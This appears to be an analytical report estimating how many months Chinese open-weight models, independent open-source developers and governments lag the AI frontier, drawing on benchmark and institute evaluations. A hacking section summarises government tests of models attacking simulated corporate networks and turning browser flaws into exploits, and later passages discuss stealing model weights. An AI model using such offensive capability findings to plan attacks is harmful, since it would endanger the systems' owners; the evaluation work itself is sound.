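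There are two plausible explanations, and both may be true. Without ARC-AGI-2, any model with V4's weaknesses would have looked closer to the frontier. The American frontier may also have moved slowly in the autumn of 2025, so that a slightly better score was enough to match models released several months later. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro scored only three and a half points above GPT-5, although it came out three months later. The ECI also gives GLM-5.2 a shorter lag than V4, which suggests that some of the gain was real. Rating both models on one fixed set of tests, including abstract reasoning, would be the cleanest check. Until then, I would treat six and eight months as estimates of roughly the same lag, with only a weak hint of a trend.

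As with V4, CAISI set up the tests carefully. It used a prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also ran a compressed version of the model because Zhipu appears to serve that version to its customers, and it checked two of Zhipu's published scores to make sure compression had not seriously harmed performance.

### Hacking

Governments are particularly interested in the lag in hacking ability. A frontier lab can monitor how customers use a closed model, block dangerous requests and ban accounts, but it can't do any of this once people can download the weights. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

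*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those requiring over ten years of experience, and each model gets five attempts per task. The second is a set of simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish with no human help. One, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

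| Chinese model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | none given; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
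| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber rating | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested internally from January to September 2025. This somewhat understates V4's lag. On The Last Ones, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking, so the best ones must have passed V4's level even earlier.

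AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier put the gap at four to eight months. That figure came from external data on models in general, so it is not an earlier point in the hacking series.

Both Chinese models were further behind on the simulated network than on the narrow tasks, which fits CAISI's finding that long and unfamiliar jobs are a weakness. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI did little to tune its setup to the Chinese models, so they may be capable of slightly better results than it measured.

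Every closed model in the table dates from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's combined rating, but the frontier had advanced a lot in those months. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos at 57%. AISI warned that its four-month estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

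*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best American models. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leaders. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

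ExploitBench shows a clearer gap between K3 and the leading models. It contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and models earn credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

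The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and their chart does not support a precise estimate. They tested K3 before Moonshot had released the weights, and its hosting setup limited which tests they could run. K3's combined cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error.

In results published on 16 October, Epoch AI ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its Cyber ECI, a version of the index restricted to hacking. It placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, at a level closed models had reached by mid-April at the latest. So the best Chinese models had probably got no further than the early part of the April jump. The lag is longer than the four months AISI reported for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks, but the tests and models were different, so this does not necessarily mean that the lag had grown.

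A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported later that month that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Low prices also help an attacker make up for an unreliable model by running it many times. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4, so an attacker could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. Repeated runs don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. But a model that succeeds once in ten tries, as K3 did, has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten more, if the tries are independent and its true success rate is one in ten.

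### The case for near parity

K3's launch in July led to much shorter estimates of the lag. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours, the first Chinese model to do so. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within three points of Claude Fable 5, the leader on its index. Fedasiuk estimated around the same time that K3 had cut the gap to something like weeks.

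He was about right on the Artificial Analysis index, where scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The author prefers the ECI as a measure of general ability because the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems and ignores how difficult each benchmark is. He accepts that the Artificial Analysis index tracks everyday usefulness quite well.

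The 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose don't show parity either. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Fable 5 on only 12. Its strengths included building web pages and writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and scaling01 put it at the frontier alongside Fable 5 in both. Writing such code is also useful for AI research itself. But on the hard mathematics of FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. As of July 2026, it is defensible to say that K3 is level with the frontier at coding, but not that it is level overall.

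Some claims of rapid convergence relied on careless arithmetic. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially", because what had taken ten months now took four. The article was about AISI's results, and if those were his source, he had compared the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoint of AISI's range fell substantially, from eight months to five and a half, but two ranges are too few to show that the fall is exponential.

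Other claims of parity use percentages. Stanford University put the American lead at 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. He used LiveBench, which tests models on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Lea called this "comparable performance", but noted that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

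### How a 3% gap can be months

The time lag implied by the 2.3-point gap on LiveBench depends on how fast the best score rises. The lag is about seven months if the score rises by four points a year, and about six weeks if it rises by 20 points a year.

CAISI's formula also shows how much scores bunch together near the top of a test. GPT-5.5 has a 460-point advantage over V4. On tasks easy enough that V4 solves 95% of them, GPT-5.5 solves 99.6%, a gap of less than five percentage points. On harder tasks, of which V4 solves 21%, the same advantage means GPT-5.5 solves 79%, a gap of 58 percentage points.

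In CAISI's results for V4, the size of the gap depended on the test. On the three mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 98.3% and V4 averaged 96.3%. Those tests alone would suggest an American lead of 2%, about the same as the figures from Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence. On PortBench, V4's score was 44% lower than GPT-5.5's. CAISI put all these tests on one scale to get its estimate of an eight-month lag.

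Percentages mislead even more with ratings, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. V4's rating of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. Adding 10,000 to every model's rating would leave all the odds unchanged, but V4 would be only 4% behind. Arena ranks models by ratings of this kind, so a percentage lead there has no clear meaning.

The fall from 15% to 3% may well reflect real improvement in DeepSeek's performance on LiveBench, and for a company choosing a model for similar work, a two-point difference hardly matters. But the fall is weak evidence about how long China would need to match the frontier on tasks that frontier models still find hard. Qian thinks the belief that China is catching up persists because fear of losing a race leads people to overreact to selected evidence, even though evaluations have kept finding Chinese models behind.

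### The standings in November 2026

Four months after K3, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had grown much larger. Each row below compares a leading closed model with a leading Chinese one, using scores published around that time.

| Date | Closed model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June, before GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |
| July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
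| September | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 or 47 | 18 or 19 |

The June scores come from Artificial Analysis' launch of a new version of the index, and the September ones from its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* and *Kimi K3 (Max)*. For November, Tom's Hardware gives K3.1 Pro 47 points, while Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives it 46.

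The rows are not on the same scale. K3's score fell from 57 to 44 between July and September because the index had changed. Fable 5.1 scores 50 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* but 53 elsewhere, probably because of another revision. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese models lost some ground in a revision shortly before its November article, especially on a measure of how often models make up answers. In July, Artificial Analysis had found that K3's hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor, K2.6. So the increase in the gap from three points to 18 overstates how much the Chinese models slipped, although a gap that large on a single date is hard to attribute to scoring changes alone.

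The 18-point gap in the November standings may amount to a fairly short lag in months, the reverse of the LiveBench case. If 50 is Fable 5.1's score on the November scale, K3.1 Pro was only three or four points behind a closed model released in September, and most of the gap came from a single jump to Fable 5.2. That would fit Raschka's count, which put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, since 93 days earlier was the start of September.

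The same Tom's Hardware article forecasts that restrictions on chips and distillation could push the lag to nine months, but it gives no calculation. It starts from a lag of three to six months, which it attributes to a September report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. That starting point is imprecise, since an earlier Tom's Hardware headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gave Mozilla's estimate as four months. The article also cites Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 and presents it as a gap in "intelligence", although Epoch AI measured only hacking.

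A nine-month lag is plausible. V4 was more than eight months behind on the ECI when it came out, and the lag would grow if the next Chinese releases were long delayed. As of late November, though, nine months was a forecast that depended on the new restrictions working, and the lags measured that autumn were between three and seven months.

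## How far behind are independent open-source developers?

Models that independent developers train themselves are one to two years behind the frontier, according to the few measurements available. The models they can download are only about six months behind, because large companies publish the weights. Nearly all published estimates of the lag for "open" AI are for these downloadable models.

### Who trains the leading open-weight models

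The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's May 2026 table came from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The table below compares several company models with two from independent developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. The independent models are Olmo 3 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect.

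| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 6 × 10²² | 0.05 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | about 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 60 |

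The company figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The Olmo figure comes from a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, applied to 32 billion parameters and about 5.7 trillion tokens. For the smaller Olmo 3 7B, the same rule gives 2.5 × 10²³ operations, close to the 2.6 × 10²³ reported in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a later Ai2 paper.

By this measure Moonshot and Zhipu are closer to Ai2 than to OpenAI. The costs of single training runs are even closer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training its 32B model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. The comparable figure for DeepSeek V3 is $5.6 million. But Ai2 spent most of those 56 days applying a recipe it had already worked out, and the $2.75 million excludes the research behind that recipe. The companies' advantage probably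 comes less from spending more on each run than from being able to pay for more runs, experiments and researchers.

Ai2 is also unusually well funded for an independent developer. According to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million in August 2025, so its results are closer to the best that independent developers can do than to what a typical university group can do.

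### The lag of their own models

Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is a fully open model, meaning that its training data and code are public as well as its weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page dates it to December 2025. Ettinger and colleagues describe it as the strongest fully open reasoning model at the time. It scored 57.5% on GPQA's science questions.

OpenAI's o1-mini was the first closed model to pass Olmo 3.1's score of 57.5% on Epoch AI's list of GPQA Diamond results. It had 60% on 12 September 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 54% in June 2024. This gives Olmo 3.1 a backward-looking lag of about 15 months.

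GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 57% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If Olmo's true score were 3.5 points lower, it would tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the lag would be about 18 months. If it were 3.5 points higher, o1-mini's high-effort setting, which scored 62%, would still match it and the lag would stay at 15 months. The two sets of scores come from different testers, but they seem comparable, since the testers' scores for each of the five other models in both sets differ by less than four points.

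The choice of test matters more. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which is the same size as Olmo 3.1, beat it by ten points on GPQA but lost by seven on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The lag would probably be shorter if measured on mathematics. But these tests are all public, and public tests tend to make the lag look shorter.

K2-V2, a fully open 70B model from the LLM360 project, did better than Olmo 3.1 on GPQA, scoring 64%. The first closed model on Epoch AI's list to score higher was o1, from December 2024, so K2-V2 was about a year behind.

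Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models need to be competitive, not just copies of models six to 12 months old. Olmo 3.1 did not meet that standard on GPQA, where it scored 57.5%. Microsoft's Phi-4 had matched that score a year earlier with less than half the parameters and slightly less training compute. Compute alone would therefore not explain the whole lag, although small models like Phi-4 are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

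The other groups' models are harder to place:

| Model | Starting point | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (Ai2) | from scratch | 57.5% on GPQA | o1-mini, September 2024 | 15 to 18 months |
| INTELLECT-1, 10B (Prime Intellect) | from scratch | about 98 on the ECI (estimated) | GPT-4, March 2023, or an older model | at least 20 months |
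| DeepHermes 3, 24B (Nous Research) | Mistral's weights | 38% on GPQA | GPT-4 preview, November 2023 | 17 months |
| s1-32B (Stanford and others) | Alibaba's weights | 59.6% on GPQA | o1-mini, September 2024 | under 5 months |

Epoch AI used Prime Intellect's reported results to estimate that INTELLECT-1, released in November 2024, scores 98 points on the index. GPT-4, released 20 months earlier, scores about 126. A closed model must have passed 98 points well before GPT-4 came out, so the lag is longer than 20 months. However, INTELLECT-1 was mainly a demonstration of a training method, so its score is weak evidence of how good a model Prime Intellect could have built in an ordinary data centre.

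The DeepHermes result is also weak evidence of how far behind independent developers are. Mistral's own tuned version of its 24B model had scored 46% two months earlier, eight points more than DeepHermes, Nous Research's version. Either the extra training made the model worse at science questions, or the testers ran it without its longer reasoning mode.

These lags are measured at release, and they grow until the developer publishes a better model. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model from April 2026, used about a quarter of the compute of Olmo 3 32B. It scored 55 on Ai2's mathematics tests for models that have not yet had their final tuning, while Qwen 3 8B, which took nearly seven times as much compute, scored 67. Ai2 may be planning a larger model, since in October 2026 it released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models, the design that most leading Chinese companies use.

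### Pooling computers over the internet

Developers without a big cluster could try to combine many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a technology giant linking its own data centres from a community training a model over the internet. Only community training would help a volunteer network, and its main technical problem is slow connections.

In the usual method, every machine keeps a full copy of the model and processes its share of each batch of text. It then sends out its gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change, so that all the copies can make the same update before the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about eight days. Training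 the model takes about 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic:

- With a method called DiLoCo, each machine makes up to 500 updates on its own before it shares the accumulated change with the others.
- Machines can send each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32.
- They can send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round.

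In INTELLECT-1, each machine made 100 updates independently before exchanging results as 8-bit numbers, which together cut traffic by a factor of about 400. The machines ran independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

The start-up Pluralis Research divides up the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of its layers. Gaming cards with little memory can then help train a model too large for any one of them to hold. This works better as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines pass between layers but quadruples the calculation. The machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

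Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successful attempts, is easier to decentralise because much of the work is generating the attempts, and a machine can do that with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. But the company started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained, and returned to a centralised setup for INTELLECT-3.

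These shortcuts make training less efficient. With DiLoCo, using eight groups of machines instead of one has the same effect on the model as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

By December 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The top of that range is about half the compute used to train Olmo 3 32B, and roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest closed models of 2025. In a bigger attempt then under way, Covenant AI was training a 72B model on a network with about one three-hundredth of the computing speed of a frontier data centre.

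The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge how long the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two older networks. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have supported a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek V4 Pro took. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and AI chips of the same value could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times larger than Grok 4's.

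The article concludes that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute for it this decade. That seems right to me, and the comparison with Bitcoin may even overstate how much compute a training network could attract. Bitcoin pays its miners automatically, while a training network would have to find someone willing to pay for a model that is probably behind the best ones and may be free to download. Still, a network the size of Folding@home could train a useful model outside any large data centre, which would make the training hard for a government to monitor.

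### What runs on a single graphics card

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that anyone with a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed just under eight months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Qwen model was six months behind.

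Epoch AI had not listed a newer version of this study by late October 2026, but its index scores allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. The first closed model to reach that level was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 145.1 in March 2025, so the lag was about 11 months.

This estimate could easily be off by a few months. The 90% interval for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151 points, although all the models on the index share much of that uncertainty. The model also has to be compressed to fit in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory, and compression may reduce its accuracy. The 11-month lag on the ECI is not directly comparable with the 2025 figures, which come from other tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown. About a year seems a reasonable planning figure for a hobbyist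 in 2026. The lag may be longer for work unlike the benchmarks, since Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for particular tests.

### Inheriting a model without the means to replace it

The short lag of s1-32B shows how much a small group can gain by starting from another developer's weights. In January 2025, researchers from Stanford University, the University of Washington, Ai2 and the company Contextual AI created it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, raising the model's GPQA Diamond score from 47% to almost 60%. Eleven months later, Ai2's Olmo 3.1, a model of the same size trained from scratch, scored slightly lower than s1-32B.

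Most of what s1-32B can do comes from Alibaba's original training, which the researchers did not have to pay for and could not have repeated. Companies that release open weights usually withhold the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. Developers can modify a model with only its weights, but the weights don't show them how to build a better one.

Hidden training data also makes it harder to learn from experiments on a downloaded model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if the data included the test questions, reinforcement learning can seem to work as well with meaningless rewards as with correct ones. A researcher could then spend months refining a technique that only helped the model recall answers it had already seen.

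A fully open release solves part of this problem. Ai2 published the data, code, intermediate versions and training logs for Olmo 3, so another group could follow the whole process. That group would still need around a thousand H100 chips for eight weeks, and would end up with a model more than a year behind the frontier. To do better, it would need more chips or new ideas, and probably both. Even Ai2 presumably relied on other developers' models for the synthetic examples it used to help teach Olmo 3 to reason.

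Independent developers therefore depend on a handful of companies continuing to publish models. If those companies stopped, developers could keep using and modifying the models they had already downloaded. But new models would have to come from groups like Ai2, and the first of these might well be worse than the ones developers already had.

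## How far behind are governments themselves?

A government's lag depends mostly on how it gets its models. It can train one, direct or take over a company within its borders, buy or download one, or steal the weights.

| Route | Lag on the day the government has the model |
|---|---|
| Training its own | about nine months for the best case, about two years for a weaker one |
| Directing or taking over a national company | the company's own lag: close to zero in the United States, about four to eight months in China |
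| Buying access to a closed model | none, for as long as the seller and its government allow it |
| Downloading an open-weight model | about six months |
| Stealing weights from a frontier lab | none |

Only the first route requires the government to be good at training models, and it is the slowest.

### Models that governments pay for

*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China. Most of the new projects build data centres. About 40% of the projects that produce models train them from scratch, and CNAS judges that all of these lag "far behind the frontier". About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. CNAS doesn't estimate the lag in months,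 but published scores allow a rough estimate for the strongest programme, which is in the United Arab Emirates.

That programme belongs to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a public university in Abu Dhabi. The university developed K2-V2, the fully open 70B model that was about a year behind on GPQA, so that model's lag is as much a government's as an independent developer's. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) reported that the model beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, then 15 months old, and came close to a larger Alibaba model from that spring. According to LLMBase's *mbzuai Models*, a reasoning version called K2 Think V2 scored 71.3% on GPQA, a level that OpenAI's o1 had passed a year earlier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K2 Think V2 scored 9.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking, released a month before it, had scored 22.3%, according to Pandaily's *Kimi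 K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models*.

MBZUAI's next model, K2 Horizon, was much better. The university released it on 3 September 2026, two weeks after CNAS published its verdict. The largest version has 375 billion parameters. The first two scores below come from *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the model page from the university's Institute of Foundation Models, and the third comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

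| Test | K2 Horizon | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0% | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 9.5 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3% | Grok 4, July 2025 | 14 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 47 | GPT-5.4, March 2026, or an older model | at least 6 months |

The GPQA lag depends on a small difference in scores. Grok 4 scored less than a point higher than K2 Horizon. The next closed models to score clearly higher came out in November, and measuring from them would make the lag about ten months. The figure for the Artificial Analysis index is only a lower bound, since GPT-5.4 scored several points above 47.

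GLM-5.2 beat K2 Horizon on 14 of the 17 tests for which the institute lists both, by a wide margin in research-level physics (20.9% to 8.6%) and by a small one in most of the agentic tasks. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. If K2 Horizon is slightly worse than GPT-5.2, it was at least nine months behind the frontier when it came out. A lag of nine or ten months therefore seems a fair estimate for the best model that any government outside China and the United States has openly paid for. That is a few months longer than the lag of the leading Chinese companies, and shorter than that of Ai2's Olmo.

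Switzerland's Apertus used more computing power but did worse. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025 (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). This is one practitioner's judgement, but the developers' own benchmarks also show the 70B model well behind open-weight models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

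A shortage of chips for the final run can't explain this. *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports that the team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The largest K2 Horizon model may have needed only half as much compute. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) says that four of the six K2 Horizon models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. If the largest is one of them, the same rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token.

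The Swiss team probably lacked both data and later training. It used only public data that it could document and that met copyright requirements, while about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Horizon training text were synthetic. It also had a different aim. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which announced an updated version, project leader Imanol Schlag says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate confidential documents, and a two-year lag may not matter for that job.

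Other governments' models are harder to date:

- The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, had one of the strongest open-weight models in 2023 with Falcon 180B. Circuit's *Mideast companies reconsider the high cost of AI leadership*, summarising a Bloomberg report, describes Falcon as far behind the global leaders since then. Falcon H1 came first in a 2026 index that Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* covers, but the index measures such things as state ownership and local language skills.
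- India presented two state-backed models, Sarvam and Param2, at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. CNAS includes both in its general verdict.
- South Korea has working programmes for computing, data and models. One of its newer projects is a model for shipbuilding, which general benchmarks would not measure well.
- Russia's best-known model, GigaChat, comes from Sberbank, a bank that the state controls, so it falls between the first two routes.

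None of these is known to be near the frontier. A government that needs a strong general model soon would do better to use someone else's.

### China's laboratories and its companies

China's state-backed laboratories don't train its leading models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence started early, presenting Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021 with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. But Tang Jie, who led that work, also co-founded the company Zhipu, whose GLM models have since become some of the strongest in the country. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a budget and a capable staff, yet it chose to build Intern-S1, its scientific model of July 2025, on a language model that Alibaba had published three months earlier.

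The Chinese state's best option is therefore to get a strong model from the companies, and it has several ways to do so. A 2017 law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Beijing has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on private firms whose AI has defence uses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and in March 2026 it announced plans to expand this support. American officials disagree about how much of a threat the resulting products pose.

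If a company had a better model than the ones it has released, a state that took a copy would be somewhat less far behind than the company appears to be. The state could also try to shorten the lag by ordering companies to share data, chips and engineers. Chinese companies each have their own chips and engineers, and Qian notes that they have little incentive to exchange data with each other. It is uncertain whether forced sharing would help, because a merger takes time, some of the best engineers might leave, and competition between the companies probably accounts for part of their speed.

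Having access to a strong model also doesn't mean a government will use it well. In 2024, researchers from institutes under the People's Liberation Army published work on ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had adapted from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, although far better open-weight models were available by then. Published papers are weak evidence of what an army actually uses, and the Chinese military has since had much stronger domestic models to choose from. But the example suggests a ministry's working systems can be well behind the models it could download for free.

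### The United States relies on its labs

No American agency is publicly known to train frontier models. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, treated a national programme as a possibility. The government buys AI from companies instead, and by July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The closest to a publicly funded American language model is Olmo, whose developer, Ai2, receives support from the National Science Foundation. Olmo 3.1 was 15 to 18 months behind the frontier.

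Governments lag mostly because the money and people are at companies. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Fudan University's commentary on Stanford's AI Index. A government agency that wanted to match them would have to outbid them for chips and researchers.

The US government has almost no lag as a customer of the frontier labs, and it has legal power over them that no foreign buyer has. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the company responded by shutting off access for everyone. This shows that Washington can block a model quickly, but taking one over would be harder because the government would need the lab's staff to keep running and improving it.

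### Buying and downloading

The June shutdown also shows the risk to every other government that buys its AI. A foreign ministry that had built its work on Fable 5 went from having no lag to relying on its next-best model within a day. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that even where a government runs American AI in its own data centre, the chips, models and cloud software remain under American control or of American origin.

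Combining several bought models still leaves the buyer dependent on other developers. Tokyo-based Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra system, for example, switches between publicly available models. According to Axios, the company claims the system can match Mythos without the risk of export controls. Even if that is true, the system can only be as current as the models other developers let it use.

Developers can't recall weights that a government has already downloaded, so a government that wants independence has good reason to accept the six-month lag of the best open-weight models. Many governments accept a longer lag. CNAS finds that most state-backed model projects with a known base fine-tune a foreign open-weight model, and that the most common base is still Llama. The best Chinese models passed Llama long ago. Governments may prefer Llama because they started when it was the obvious choice, or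 because they distrust Chinese models. Even so, projects in five countries, including Egypt and Singapore, use Alibaba's Qwen as their base.

Iran also relies mainly on adapted open-source models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. A sanctioned state that can't buy from American labs and has no strong AI company of its own is therefore about six months behind the frontier if it keeps up with new open-source releases and has the hardware to run them.

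### Stealing the weights

A finished model is a set of files. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state that copied the weights of a frontier lab's best model could be running that model within days if it had enough chips. If the lab had not yet released the model, the state would have a better one than the lab's customers can use.

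How hard it would be to steal a model's weights depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of the question. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 3 should stop a criminal group or an insider, with about ten people and $1 million. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of a leading intelligence service. Level 5 should stop that service's top-priority operations, which might take years, a thousand people and $1 billion.

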